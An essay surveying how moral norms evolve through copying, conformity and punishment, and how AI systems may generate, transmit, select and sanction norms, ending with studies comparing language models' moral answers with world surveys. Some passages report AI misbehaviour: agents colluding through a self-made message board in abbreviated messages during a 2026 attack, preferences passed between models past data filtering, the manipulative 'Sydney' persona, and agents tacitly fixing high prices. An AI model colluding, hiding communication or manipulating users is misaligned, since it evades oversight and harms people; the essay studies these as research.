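# AI systems as participants in the cultural evolution of moral norms

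## How moral norms evolve and what convergence on shared values means

A moral norm is a shared rule about how one ought to act, which people uphold through approval, blame or punishment. Examples include the duty to keep promises and rules about who owes care to an ageing parent. Such rules differ between societies and change within them, partly because people argue about them and partly because people copy, teach, adjust to, reward and punish one another. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now take part in this process by answering moral questions, rewording what people write to each other and judging conduct. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines its title term as culture that machines mediate or generate. The theory it applies predates these machines and starts with how norms spread among people.

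### Norms, conventions and cultural evolution

A convention is a shared way of acting that each person follows because others do, such as driving on the left, and it need not carry moral weight. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) connects norms to conventions through sanctions, which are any words or acts that convey approval or disapproval. On this account, people reproduce a convention because of the weight of precedent, and a behaviour becomes normative when a community conventionally approves of it or disapproves of its opposite. Blame is therefore itself a convention, and children learn what to scold by watching what others scold. This definition is broader than morality, since it covers dress codes as well as rules against cruelty. According to *Human and nonhuman norms* (2024), some theorists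 use a stricter definition, under which a social norm exists only where third parties, people unaffected by the breach, punish it.

Cultural evolution is the process by which socially learned beliefs and practices become more or less common through variation, transmission and selection. One such belief is about whether a family should tell a dying relative the truth about the illness.

Variation means that people hold more than one answer. Some families tell the patient, some shield the patient, and others wait until the patient asks. New answers appear when someone improvises at a bedside or combines two old ones. Transmission means that people learn answers from one another, as when a daughter watches how her parents handle her grandfather's death, or a nurse explains to a family what is customary. An answer can change along the way, so "wait until he asks" may reach the next listener as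 "don't tell him". Selection happens when people adopt one answer more readily than its rivals and it becomes more common. An answer may spread because it is easier to remember or because a respected doctor supports it, even if it is not the wiser one.

### Whom people copy, and what they copy

The simplest learner copies somebody at random. If 70% of families tell, such a learner tells with a probability of 0.7, so on average the share doesn't change. Chance still moves it a little each time, which cultural evolutionists call drift. In *Model 5*, a chapter of Alex Mesoudi's online tutorial on simulating cultural change, random copying among 1,000 simulated people keeps the share close to its starting value. Among ten families, drift could eliminate one of the answers within a few rounds, even if nobody preferred the other.

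Real learners are choosier about whom they copy. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, model people who copy whoever does best (payoff-biased copying) and who also tend to do what most others do. If families who told a dying relative the truth seem to have had calmer last weeks, their neighbours may copy them. In the closely related prestige-biased copying, the learner imitates someone others admire, perhaps the senior nurse on the ward, and may pick up her view on truth-telling along with habits unrelated to why she is admired. Henrich and Boyd regard these rules as shortcuts that save people from having to try everything themselves. The shortcuts work well on average but sometimes spread behaviour that harms the people who adopt it.

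Content bias is a tendency to remember, alter or pass on some material rather than other material because of the content itself, regardless of who shares it or how many people agree with it. *Formalising prestige bias* (2024) lists possible examples from psychological studies, including biases for emotional content and for content that fits gender stereotypes. A story about a man who never got to say goodbye because nobody told him he was dying will probably spread further than a story about a tactful silence.

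The anthropologist Dan Sperber argued that people rarely copy an idea exactly, but reconstruct it from what they heard and tend to change it in similar ways. He called the forms that ideas drift towards "attractors". Suppose that in every round, 6% of people who hear "shield him" come away with "tell him", while 2% of those who hear "tell him" come away with "shield him". The share of a town that holds "tell him" will settle at 75%, whether it starts at 5% or 95%. At that point the two flows balance, because 6% of the remaining 25% equals 2% of the 75%.

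*Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity* reports a similar result from an experiment in which people could leave either a drawing or a piece of writing on a card. Participants slightly preferred writing and copied roughly in proportion to what was on display. From this, the researchers projected that a display of only drawings would drift to about 80% writing over successive sessions, though they did not run that longer experiment. The projection shows how a small preference, repeated, can determine what a population ends up doing.

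### Conformist transmission

Under an attractor the starting point washes out. Under conformist transmission it settles everything.

Conformist transmission is a tendency to adopt the majority's variant with a probability higher than that variant's share of the population. When 70% tell, a conformist in this sense tells with a probability above 0.7. The random copier above tells with a probability of 0.7, so it does not qualify, although people would ordinarily call it a conformist.

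The standard model comes from a 1985 book by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the mathematical study of cultural evolution, and *Model 5* derives it step by step. Each learner meets three people at random, the smallest number that can split into a majority and a minority. If all three agree, the learner copies them. If two of the three tell, the learner tells with probability 2/3 + D/3, where D measures the strength of conformity. If only one tells, the probability is 1/3 − D/3. At D = 0, the learner's chance of telling equals the share of the three who tell, and at D = 1 the learner always follows the majority. Here is one round with D = 0.3 in a town where 60% of families tell.

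| Tellers among the three | Chance of meeting such a trio | Chance that the learner tells | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.216 | 1 | 0.2160 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.767 | 0.3312 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 0.233 | 0.0672 |
| 0 | 0.064 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.6144. With p for the current share and p′ for the next one, the same sum for any starting share simplifies to

p′ = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The last factor is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below it, so whichever answer has the majority gains. At 60%, the town moves to 61.4%. A second town with the same people and learning habits, but a starting share of 40%, moves to 38.6%. After ten rounds the towns are at about 83% and 17%, and after twenty they are at about 99% and 1%. An even split is also a balance point, but any chance departure from it grows. In Mesoudi's tutorial, 1,000 simulated people start at 50% with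 full conformity, and some runs end with everyone holding one trait while others end with everyone holding the other. The average over all the runs stays near one half, as it does under random copying, so the average alone doesn't show the effect of conformity.

Conformity can also keep out an improvement. Henrich and Boyd put the conformist term into one equation with payoffs:

change in p = p(1 − p)[(1 − α)βΔb + α(2p − 1)].

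Here α is the weight that people give to the majority, Δb is how much more benefit the first variant brings, and β rescales that advantage to run from −1 to 1. If α is 0.3 and only 10% of families follow the more beneficial rule, the pull of the majority is 0.3 × (−0.8), or −0.24. The more beneficial rule then spreads only if its scaled advantage exceeds 0.24/0.7, about a third of the largest possible advantage. With a smaller advantage, it dies out.

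Researchers dispute how strongly real people conform in this sense. Mesoudi's tutorial cites three experimental studies that found such conformity, but the card experiment found at most a weak version. *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* shows that the S-shaped curve researchers often treat as a distinctive sign of conformity can arise even when nobody has a conformist bias, for instance when some individuals are more conspicuous and so get copied more. The equation is best read as showing that identical people with identical habits can arrive at opposite norms. It does not establish that any particular norm arose this way.

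### Why punishment can hold almost any norm in place

Suppose nobody in a town tells dying relatives that they are dying, and anyone who does is shunned for months. A son who would rather tell then has a reason to keep quiet. But shunning is also unpleasant for the people who do it, if only because it makes funerals awkward. A cousin who keeps the truth from his own dying relatives but never shuns anyone is therefore slightly better off than the neighbours who do. Theorists call him a second-order free rider. If people copy whoever does best, the shunning fades, and the norm may fade too.

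In 1992 Boyd and Richerson proposed a solution in which punishers also punish those who fail to punish. Once the cousin who doesn't bother to punish is shunned too, he no longer benefits from staying out of it. The argument works for any rule, provided the penalty outweighs the burden of complying, so it applies to a rule to tell as well as a rule to shield. This is why their paper is titled *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*.

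The weak point is the assumption that people punish non-punishers, which *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* calls questionable for real human beings. Henrich and Boyd also doubted the endless regress, in which people punish those who fail to punish the non-punishers, and wrote that it "seems like a mathematical trick". Their alternative requires only a finite number of levels of punishment and a little conformity. When nearly everyone complies, punishers have only rare mistakes to punish, so their disadvantage against free riders is small. The disadvantage shrinks at each further level because there is less to punish, until even a weak tendency to copy the majority outweighs it. Punishment at that level then sustains punishment at the level below, and so on down to compliance with the original rule.

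In a hypothetical group of 20, people make mistakes 2% of the time, and punishing someone lowers the punisher's payoff by half as much as the target's. By Henrich and Boyd's formulas, conformity would need a weight α above 0.5 to sustain cooperation without punishment when cooperating lowers a person's own payoff. They consider such a weight extremely unlikely because a society with it could never adopt anything new. A weight of about 0.01 is enough to sustain the punishment of defectors, and 0.004 is enough to sustain the punishment of non-punishers.

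Laboratory evidence gives this limited support. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017) took a well-known game in which punishment helps people to cooperate and altered it slightly so that contributing became destructive. Some players contributed anyway and tended to punish those who did not. However, many players contributed very little, and the researchers say that an odd sort of social preference, with no norm behind it, might explain the pattern. *Human and nonhuman norms* also reports considerable disagreement about how much people punish at their own expense outside economic games and outside Western societies.

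A population can have several stable outcomes, and in Henrich and Boyd's model universal free-riding with no punishment is one of them. They suggest that competition between groups then helps select among these outcomes. Groups with more productive norms grow faster or win wars, and their neighbours imitate them because they are visibly better off. This could lead many societies to adopt the same norm without anyone reasoning about it. But the norm that spread would be the one with the higher average payoff, and such a norm can still treat some people badly.

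### The donation game and indirect reciprocity

Much of the research on how cooperation evolves uses the donation game, in which a player may give up some points, say 1, so that another player gains more, say 3. If two players help each other, both gain 2 points, and if neither helps, both gain nothing. But refusing saves a point whatever the other player does, so players who care only about points and never meet again will not help. Indirect reciprocity is one way to make helping worthwhile. Helping earns a good reputation, which third parties reward. With these numbers, giving up 1 point now is worthwhile if it raises the chance of receiving 3 from somebody later by more than one third. The community also needs a rule for assigning reputations. For example, it must decide whether Anna loses her good reputation when she refuses to help Ben, who is known for not helping others. Communities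 could decide this differently, and the rule they choose is itself a moral norm that affects how much helping survives.

### Actual and idealized convergence

Humanity's convergence on shared values can mean two different things. Actual convergence happens when the norms that people or groups hold become more alike over time. Idealized convergence is the agreement people would supposedly reach if they were better informed and reflected longer. Nobody can observe idealized convergence, so its defenders have to argue for it.

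The best-known example from AI is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), then at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky asked what goal programmers should give an extremely powerful AI, and argued that they should not write down moral principles of their own. He first imagines a man named Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so there is a good sense in which Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to morals. He proposes that the AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had "grown up farther together", and should act where those extrapolated wishes agree. The strength and clarity of a preference matter as well as how many people hold it, so a weak and confused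 preference of 60% of humanity might yield to a strong and clear preference of 10%. The AI should leave options open where the future depends on decisions that humanity has not yet made.

The phrase about growing up together is important because it requires the extrapolation to include how people affect one another, in particular the "memetic and social forces contributing to niceness". Yudkowsky did not want to predict what each person would conclude "alone in a padded cell". The idealized process therefore still includes copying and persuasion, which raises the question of whose influence belongs in it. Arguments about AI's share in moral agreement bear on that question. Yudkowsky thought different reasonable ways of setting up the procedure might lead to the same endpoint or to several, each the best by its own standard, and he accepted either outcome so long as the result was a good place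 to live. He described the essay as already obsolete and said he might scrap the idea within a year.

Leibo and colleagues think societies hold together, despite differences that argument cannot remove, because they have ways of settling conflicts. They reject the view of society they find behind such proposals, that all disagreement comes from misunderstanding and everyone's better self would endorse the same objective. If they are right, there may be little idealized convergence to find, and trying to enforce it may amount to one group imposing its values on the others.

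The conformist towns show why actual agreement cannot settle this dispute for either side. After twenty rounds, nearly everyone in one town favors telling and nearly everyone in the other favors shielding. People in each town could mistake their consensus for the result of long reflection, when the towns differed only in their starting shares, 60% in one and 40% in the other. Agreement is evidence of what informed people would endorse only to the extent that information and reflection produced it. Lasting disagreement does not settle the dispute either, since it may rest on ignorance that better information would correct.

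### Homogenization and redirection

Homogenization is a fall in the variety of norms or views between people or groups. One simple measure of variety is the chance that two people picked at random disagree. With two possible answers, this chance is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who give one of them. If the share of tellers rises from 60% to 90%, the chance of disagreement falls from 48% to 18%. Conformity homogenizes each town in this way while pushing the two towns apart, so it matters whether a study measures variety within groups or between them.

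Redirection is a change in which norm a population moves towards, whether or not variety falls. In a town where 52% of people tell and the rest shield, conformist copying eventually makes telling unanimous. If a new head nurse first persuades 4 people in every 100 to switch from telling to shielding, the share who tell drops to 48%, and the same copying makes shielding unanimous instead. The town ends with no variety in either case, so measuring variety at the end would not reveal that the nurse reversed the outcome. Redirection can also leave as much disagreement as before, as when a town goes from 70% telling to 30% telling.

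Redirection of a norm is harder to detect than a loss of variety, which two surveys taken some years apart can reveal. To show that something redirected a norm, a researcher also needs to estimate how the norm would have changed without it. That estimate can come from a comparable population that wasn't exposed to the influence or, if there isn't one, from a model.

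## How AI enters the variation, transmission and selection of norms

The head nurse changes a town's norm from telling patients their diagnosis to shielding them from it by talking to families. A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, can also talk to families, but AI can influence the norm in other ways too. A ranking algorithm may put a story about a deathbed at the top of a daughter's feed, and she may later have a language model reword the message telling her brother about the diagnosis. These influences act at different points in the evolution of a norm, so evidence that AI has one of them does not show that it has the others.

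### Generating, transmitting and selecting

Brinkmann and colleagues distinguish four processes. Machines generate new cultural variants, transmit variants and sometimes alter them in the process, and select which variants people encounter. People also select among machines. They offer this as a framework illustrated with examples, and label their table of possible effects "tentative conjectures". Some of the most striking examples do not concern norms.

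The best-documented case of generation comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, playing one move that, by its own estimate, had a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from a human player. Human play had hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, and then it improved suddenly. Players adopted AlphaGo's moves, but they also began to find moves that resembled neither the old human play nor the machine's. So a variant made by a machine can enter human culture and set off further change. But Go has winners and losers, so AlphaGo's successor could learn from the results of 4.9 million games it played against itself in three days. No such result shows whether a moral decision was right, such as a family's decision to tell a dying man the truth.

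Brinkmann and colleagues contrast AlphaGo with language models, which mainly learn to reproduce what people have already produced. They give the example of an image generator producing an armchair in the shape of an avocado, and new moral norms from AI will probably also combine existing ideas. A model might suggest that hospitals ask every patient on admission how much they would want to know, which combines the consent form with the old rule of waiting until the patient asks. The researchers also suggest that machines, having more computing power, might rely more than people on utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their total consequences. If so, the norms that machines propose would also be more utilitarian.

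Gender stereotypes are an example of transmission that is closer to norms. Many language models associate nurses with women and doctors with men, and when people use a model to revise their writing, it can add that association to text that didn't contain it. The effect on any one letter may be slight, but Brinkmann and colleagues take it seriously because biases tend to grow stronger through repeated transmission, which is how attractors work. Suppose a rewriting tool changes "wait until he asks" to "be open with him" in 3% of the messages that pass through it, and never does the reverse. After 23 rounds of rewriting, about half of the messages that gave the original advice no longer do, although nobody has argued against it. Brinkmann and colleagues also note that machines can preserve culture, because they store it more reliably than human memory does. They expect the worst losses in communities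 whose languages supply little training data.

Recommender systems, the programs that suggest what to buy, watch or read, are the paper's main example of machine selection. A system that recommends a book to one customer because another with similar taste in films liked it is selecting culture, but not moral norms. The same kind of program can affect norms when it ranks moral talk. Platforms earn money from attention, people attend to morally charged posts, and a ranking that promotes such posts can inflate people's beliefs about how much others approve of expressing outrage. This matters a good deal if people tend to copy the majority. Suppose 30% of a town's residents would publicly shame a family for lying to a patient, and their posts make up 60% of what everyone reads. Someone who judges by the feed will mistake this minority for the majority, and conformist copying may then turn it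 into one. It is uncertain how much of this the algorithm causes. Brinkmann and colleagues note that research on "filter bubbles" first treated algorithms as decisive but has since given more weight to users' own choices.

People select among machines partly by choosing which ones to buy and partly through training, in which human raters compare a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the preferred ones. Training on human text alone gave language models a tendency to repeat users' stated views, and selection by people who like agreement could strengthen it. A family that already wants to shield the grandfather would then get a model that supports shielding him. However, Leibo and colleagues argue that raters often act more like jurors than voters, because the developer asks them to apply a rubric regardless of their own preferences. In those cases, the few people who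 wrote the rubric do the selecting.

People can also select against machines altogether. Readers may find a machine's message of sympathy more empathic than a human's and still value it less once they learn that a machine wrote it, because they are comforted partly by knowing that someone made the effort to write. This reaction could easily lead to a norm against machine-written condolences.

### Norms that evolve among machines

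These processes all involve people, but Leibo and colleagues ask whether norms could also evolve among machines alone. They think it would be enough for machines that can learn and apply norms to copy them imperfectly, so that new variants occasionally appear, and for selection among the machines to correlate with the norms they follow. They expect this correlation because appropriate behavior makes communication more efficient.

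Suppose companies use AI agents, which are language models set up to act over many steps, to negotiate delivery dates with one another. At first, 95% of the agents conceal their client's real deadline, and the other 5% disclose it when a negotiation begins because companies copied some instructions carelessly. Agents that disclose finish negotiating sooner, so each month companies copy their set-ups 10% more often than those of agents that conceal. The ratio of disclosing to concealing agents therefore grows by 10% a month, and disclosing agents become the majority after 31 months. The habit would never have appeared if companies had copied the instructions perfectly. If disclosure had not affected which set-ups companies copied, its share would have changed only by chance.

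In this example, a convention has evolved. Under Leibo and colleagues' definition, it becomes a norm once the agents conventionally penalize concealment. The researchers suggest that machines could do this by restricting one another's access to data, computing power or network connections. The argument is hard to reject because its two conditions are easy to meet, but such weak conditions also limit what it establishes. It does not indicate how fast such norms would change or in which direction.

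Copying among machines may also escape human inspection. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which one model acquired another's preference by training only on its output in an unrelated domain, such as sequences of numbers. This happened even after aggressive filtering had removed every reference to the preference, so a developer who read the training data for objectionable norms would not find them.

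Leibo and colleagues then describe how machine culture can in turn influence people. This requires that at least some machines interact with both people and other machines, or that people watch machines interact with each other. Machines that interact with both can then sanction people. A chatbot might mildly scold a user who asks how to cheat in an exam, or explain what polite wording would look like. Leibo and colleagues say this is already happening, since models challenge users' premises and pass judgment on politicians when asked, and judgments that enough people read will affect what people in the culture consider appropriate. Refusals are a doubtful case, because Leibo and colleagues claim only that a refusal may feel like a sanction to some users, and others presumably take it for a fault in the product. Experiments on people are needed to find out whether anyone retains what a machine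 teaches in this way.

AI can also influence norms through training data. Text that models write ends up on the internet, developers train later models on it, and those models may come to learn moral common sense from other machines. Leibo and colleagues consider this a safety risk if people have no way to sanction the machines in turn, because the norms could drift away from human values. But they think purely artificial societies are unlikely on Earth because human institutions are so entrenched, and they expect humans and machines to share institutions that descend from existing ones.

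In 2024, machines did not usually address each other in ordinary language, but that has changed. Guilbeault and colleagues cite the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents discovered one another, set up a message board and colluded in abbreviated messages to do better on very hard tasks. The incident shows that agents can coordinate without anyone arranging it. Showing that they had a norm would require further evidence, such as agents penalizing others that failed to cooperate.

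### Whether selection favors what suits AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover. It includes a hypothesis about which norms would gain if AI affects which ones spread. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that beliefs and practices have so far needed human hosts, so a practice that badly damaged the communities that followed it tended to disappear along with them. This put a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become. Once AI systems can create, spread and select cultural material, selection might favor variants that are easy for AI to understand or transmit, or that benefit AI systems, which would weaken that limit.

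Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit norms, such as how close to stand to someone, which are hard to put into words. The distinction can be extended to how AI systems transmit norms, though they do not use it that way. In medicine, "Tell the patient the truth" is an explicit norm, while an experienced nurse's practice of judging from a patient's face when he is ready to hear it is implicit. A system that works on text will probably transmit the rule more faithfully than the practice, so heavy use of such systems could favor rules over tact. However, models do absorb many unstated patterns from text, so the difference may turn out to be small.

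Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. It was emotionally volatile, defensive about its identity and sometimes hostile or manipulative. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the coverage became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behavior in models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and vendors usually modify their public models to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues say that the actual harm was small and that Sydney could be seen as an early case of a cultural strain that spreads because machines reproduce it easily.

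The Sydney example shows a complete loop, from a model's output through human culture into other models, but it is much weaker evidence about what drove the loop. People spread it because a chatbot having a breakdown makes a good story, which is ordinary human content bias. Other models may reproduce Sydney easily only because so much had been written about it. Testing whether some personalities are easier to elicit than others would require comparing ones with equal coverage in the training data. The example does not support the third part of the hypothesis, that selection favors what benefits AI systems, because vendors responded by suppressing the pattern. Sydney was also a personality that came with no rule about how anyone ought to act.

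The argument about hosts also applies less directly to moral norms than to songs or conspiracy theories. A norm about dying relatives consists of what families do and what their neighbors blame them for. A model can keep the rule in circulation and recommend it, but a town doesn't have that norm unless some people follow it. The argument is stronger for norms that govern how machines deal with each other and for human norms that machines help to enforce.

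### Large models as a technology like print or markets

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that treating AI systems as agents is a basic mistake. They place large models in the same family as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have accumulated. A market price condenses countless facts about production into one number, which leaves a lot out but lets buyers act without knowing those facts. A large model does something similar with written culture. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is, on this account, in a "technically mediated relationship" with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. A family that asks what to tell a dying grandfather is likewise drawing on what other people have written about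 deathbeds. Because the answer arrives as conversation, people imagine a character behind it, as they do with Peter Rabbit.

Cosma Shalizi, one of the four authors, defines a cultural technology more narrowly in his own post, as a technology that modifies the process of transmission itself, as printing and sound recording do (Shalizi 2025). He sees language models as a new form of information retrieval more than as minds. *AI as Social Technology*, which builds on the same work, calls it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

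Farrell and colleagues say that seeing models as cultural technologies implies a greater potential impact, given how print and markets changed the societies that adopted them. They say models could homogenize culture because they are most accurate about situations that are common in their training data and least accurate about rare or new ones. A family with an unusual custom, for example, may get advice suited to more typical families. They leave open whether homogenization will prevail, because people could also build systems in which models with different perspectives debate one another. They also point out that earlier technologies acquired restraints, such as libel law for print, only after sustained effort by people inside and outside those industries.

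Farrell and colleagues disagree with Brinkmann and colleagues mainly about variation. Both papers compare AI with the printing press and expect it to change transmission. Farrell and colleagues hold that individual humans create new beliefs and values, which cultural technologies then organize and pass on, whereas Brinkmann and colleagues count machines among the creators. AlphaGo's successor found strong strategies without studying any human games, which is a problem for any view that reduces all AI to retrieval. But Farrell and colleagues were writing about large models and explicitly excluded other kinds of system. They accepted that an artificial system might one day have the capacities of an agent, but in early 2025 they considered all artificial systems very far from that.

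That estimate is now more out of date than the rest of the argument. Developers now run language models as agents that pursue tasks over long periods, and the July 2026 attack is hard to describe as information retrieval. But agents that collude to do better on a task somebody set them have not invented a value by doing so. The claim that people supply the material still holds for the origin of moral norms.

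### What "participant" has to mean

Some of this dispute is about what "participant" means. One definition requires an agent with aims of its own, and Farrell and colleagues deny that large models meet it. Leibo and colleagues instead describe an actor who takes part in a community and has obligations there. Under that definition, whether an AI system counts depends partly on whether people recognize it as a member, much as the law recognizes corporations. Neither definition helps much in interpreting the evidence. An experiment could find that a chatbot's advice changed what families tell the dying without showing that the chatbot has aims or that anyone regards it as a member of the community.

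A weaker meaning of participation is enough here: an AI system participates in the evolution of a norm if its own regular tendencies affect which variant spreads. Replacing a printing press with another of the same kind doesn't change the pamphlet, but replacing one language model with another may change the advice a family gets on the same question. If every available model had the same tendency, swapping them would not reveal its effect, and the comparison would have to be with families who used no model. Ranking algorithms also meet this low standard, as do voting rules, since two rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. A model that gave each family exactly the advice it would have got from its neighbors would not meet it. Farrell and colleagues could accept that AI systems participate in this sense without giving up anything they say about agents.

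It covers five roles, which call for different evidence.

| Role | What the system does in the truth-telling case | What a study has to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Rewords or summarizes what one relative writes to another | The message before and after |
| Adviser | Answers a family that asks what to do | What families do with and without the advice |
| Source of variants | Proposes a practice that nobody in the town had | The practices in use before and after, and where each new one came from |
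| Selector | Ranks the stories and opinions that people read | Which answer spreads under different rankings |
| Sanctioner | Praises or scolds a family for its choice, or refuses to help with it | What people do after praise, scolding or refusal |

A single chatbot can play several of these roles within an hour, but the roles differ in whether the person influenced knows the source. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice knows where the advice came from and can discount it. If a woman has the chatbot reword a message to her brother, he believes that he is reading her own words and has no reason to discount them.

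A model differs from a human adviser mainly in its reach. The head nurse affects one town, while the same model can advise every town at once. In the earlier example of two conformist towns, one starts with 60% who tell and the other with 40%, and left alone they move to opposite norms. If a model persuades one in five of those who shield in each town to tell instead, the shares rise to 68% and 52%. Both are now above one half, so conformity carries both towns to telling. Brinkmann and colleagues worry about this kind of convergence if a few large models dominate the market. They also worry about the opposite outcome, in which personalized models confirm whatever each user already believes. The two towns would then stay apart and perhaps settle into their opposite norms sooner.

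AI's role as a source of new variants is the hardest to establish. A model recombines what people have written, so a practice it suggests may be new to a town but old somewhere else. The practice affects the norm only if people copy it.

Sanctions from AI systems could matter because they avoid the second-order free-rider problem, in which people leave the burden of punishing to others. A chatbot that scolds or refuses has no such burden, and it does not copy people who have stopped punishing. If people take its responses seriously, it could therefore help keep a norm in place after most of them have stopped enforcing it. The effect depends heavily on that condition, because a chatbot's scolding may be merely annoying, unlike being shunned by a town for months.

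### Reading a culture while changing it

Guilbeault and colleagues unsurprisingly accept the comparison with print and markets, since James Evans co-wrote both papers. But they also call the model "a new actor" that is rewriting the culture it describes. They acknowledge a mild tension between treating models as instruments for studying culture and as forces within it, and they keep both views because the same machinery serves both functions.

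Language models can help researchers predict a group's arguments. Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans used GPT-3, trained on text written before the COVID pandemic, to predict what Republicans and Democrats would later argue about vaccine mandates. Anyone who can predict a group's arguments can also write messages aimed at that group. Guilbeault and colleagues compare this to a pollster who discovers a cluster of voters and advises campaigns on how to reach them, which changes the cluster. They add that AI systems mediating between people can change which agreements those people reach. A model that drafts the messages in a family quarrel over a diagnosis might propose a compromise that neither side would have found. But AI agents can also coordinate in ways people do not want. In pricing experiments, they have settled on high prices without any explicit agreement.

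Guilbeault and colleagues derive from this what they "playfully" call an uncertainty principle, which holds that the more precisely AI measures the state of a culture, the less reliably anyone can forecast where it is going. The comparison with quantum physics is too strong, because Heisenberg's principle sets an exact lower limit on the product of two uncertainties, and the cultural version has no such quantity. Part of the support they cite for worsening forecasts is research on model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on machine-made text lose fidelity and range. That research does not show that predictions about people have become less accurate. They also warn that AI may homogenize culture, which should in some respects make it easier to predict. Forecasters who know which way a model pushes culture can also account for that influence.

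To show that AI redirected a norm, researchers need a baseline estimate of how the norm would have changed without AI. Brinkmann and colleagues list the difficulty of establishing such a baseline among the field's open problems. If researchers estimate it with a recent language model, the baseline may already include some of the influence they want to subtract, because the model was trained on text partly generated by earlier models. A model trained only on text written before chatbots came into wide use would avoid this problem, but it would have no information about later events, such as a change in the law on patients' rights, that could have moved the norm without AI.

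## Measurements of the moral views that language models pass on

Researchers need to know a language model's own tendencies before they can tell whether it affects which norms spread. Some ask models survey questions and compare the answers with those of human populations. Others pass a text through a model, often many times, and compare the output with the original. Both methods measure the model's tendencies but not its effect on users.

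### The same survey, put to people and to a model

The widest comparison, in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026), covers about 90 countries and territories. It uses 13 questions that are worded identically in the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, two large international surveys. Each question is about how far an act, such as divorce or taking a bribe, can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The researchers put the questions to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ten times in every language the surveys had used in each country. They averaged the ten answers in each language, then combined these averages for each country, weighting each language by the share of the country's respondents who had taken the survey in it.

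The model's answers varied by language, but the variation didn't track what people in those countries think. The answers matched the survey best in English-speaking and Western European countries. To measure how much countries differed from each other, the researchers calculated a distance for each pair (the square root of the average squared difference across the questions), once from the survey and once from the model's answers. Western countries were mostly closer to non-Western ones in the model's answers than in the survey, while distances within each group were about the same or slightly larger.

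This overall narrowing hides large differences between kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Acts | The model's answers, compared with the surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Civic honesty | Claiming undeserved benefits, dodging fares, cheating on taxes, taking bribes | Close to "never justifiable" almost everywhere, and stricter than most populations |
| Personal and bioethical | Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Bunched in the range typical of Western countries |
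| Public order | Death penalty, suicide, prostitution | More accepting than non-Western populations, with no consistent direction in the West |
| Political violence | Political violence | Generally more accepting than people are, and more varied between countries |

Only the personal and bioethical questions show a clear pull towards Western values, and Vicario and colleagues attribute most of the narrowing of the gap between Western and other countries to these questions. They are inconsistent about the direction of the pull. In their results section, they describe the model as more restrictive than non-Western populations on these questions, but in their discussion they write that Western countries accept these acts more and that the model's answers fall within the Western range. If the discussion is right, the model must be more permissive than non-Western populations, and "restrictive"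 is probably a mistake.

On civic honesty the model also homogenizes, but towards a stricter view than most populations hold, including Western ones. On political violence its answers vary more than people's do. People nearly everywhere told the surveys that political violence is hard to justify, while the model's answers in many languages shifted to the middle of the scale, so the extra variety doesn't reflect real differences between populations. This result also rests on a single question, and the researchers suspect that the answers depend on how the model interprets the phrase "political violence". The paper shows the size of all these shifts in scatterplots but gives no average for each kind of question, so the pattern across the table is better supported than any ranking of the effects by size.

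Some of the narrowing also comes from the method. The researchers told the model which language to answer in, but not which country it was answering for. Twelve of the countries and territories ran the survey entirely in Spanish, so all twelve get the same model answers, even where Mexicans and Argentines disagree. Kenya ran 86% of its survey in English and the rest in Swahili, so a five-point difference between the model's English and Swahili answers would become a difference of only 0.7 points between Britain and Kenya. The method shows fairly well what happens when a Kenyan types a question in English without saying where she lives, but it is a poor test of whether the model could give a Kenyan answer if she told it.

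### Asking a model what other people think

Telling the model which country to consider does not solve the problem. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compares models' estimates of the moral values of 48 nations with survey answers from 90,802 people. The full paper, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The questionnaire measures care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity, each on a scale from 1 to 5. According to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, the researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would respond, repeated every question ten times and collected 103,680 answers. They ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and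 Google's Gemini Pro.

The models overestimated how much people in the United States, Canada and Australia care about morality overall, and underestimated it for Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Among the six values, the models tended to overestimate care and underestimate purity and equality. The researchers combined each country's six errors into a single Euclidean distance, so a model that was half a point off on every value would score about 1.2. These distances were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

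Zewail and colleagues tested whether English prompts caused the underestimates for non-Western populations. They surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries in local languages and prompted the models in those languages too. The underestimates remained, as they did under a second theory of morality with data from 63 countries. The main human sample came from the internet, so it may overrepresent educated and well-connected people, although the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

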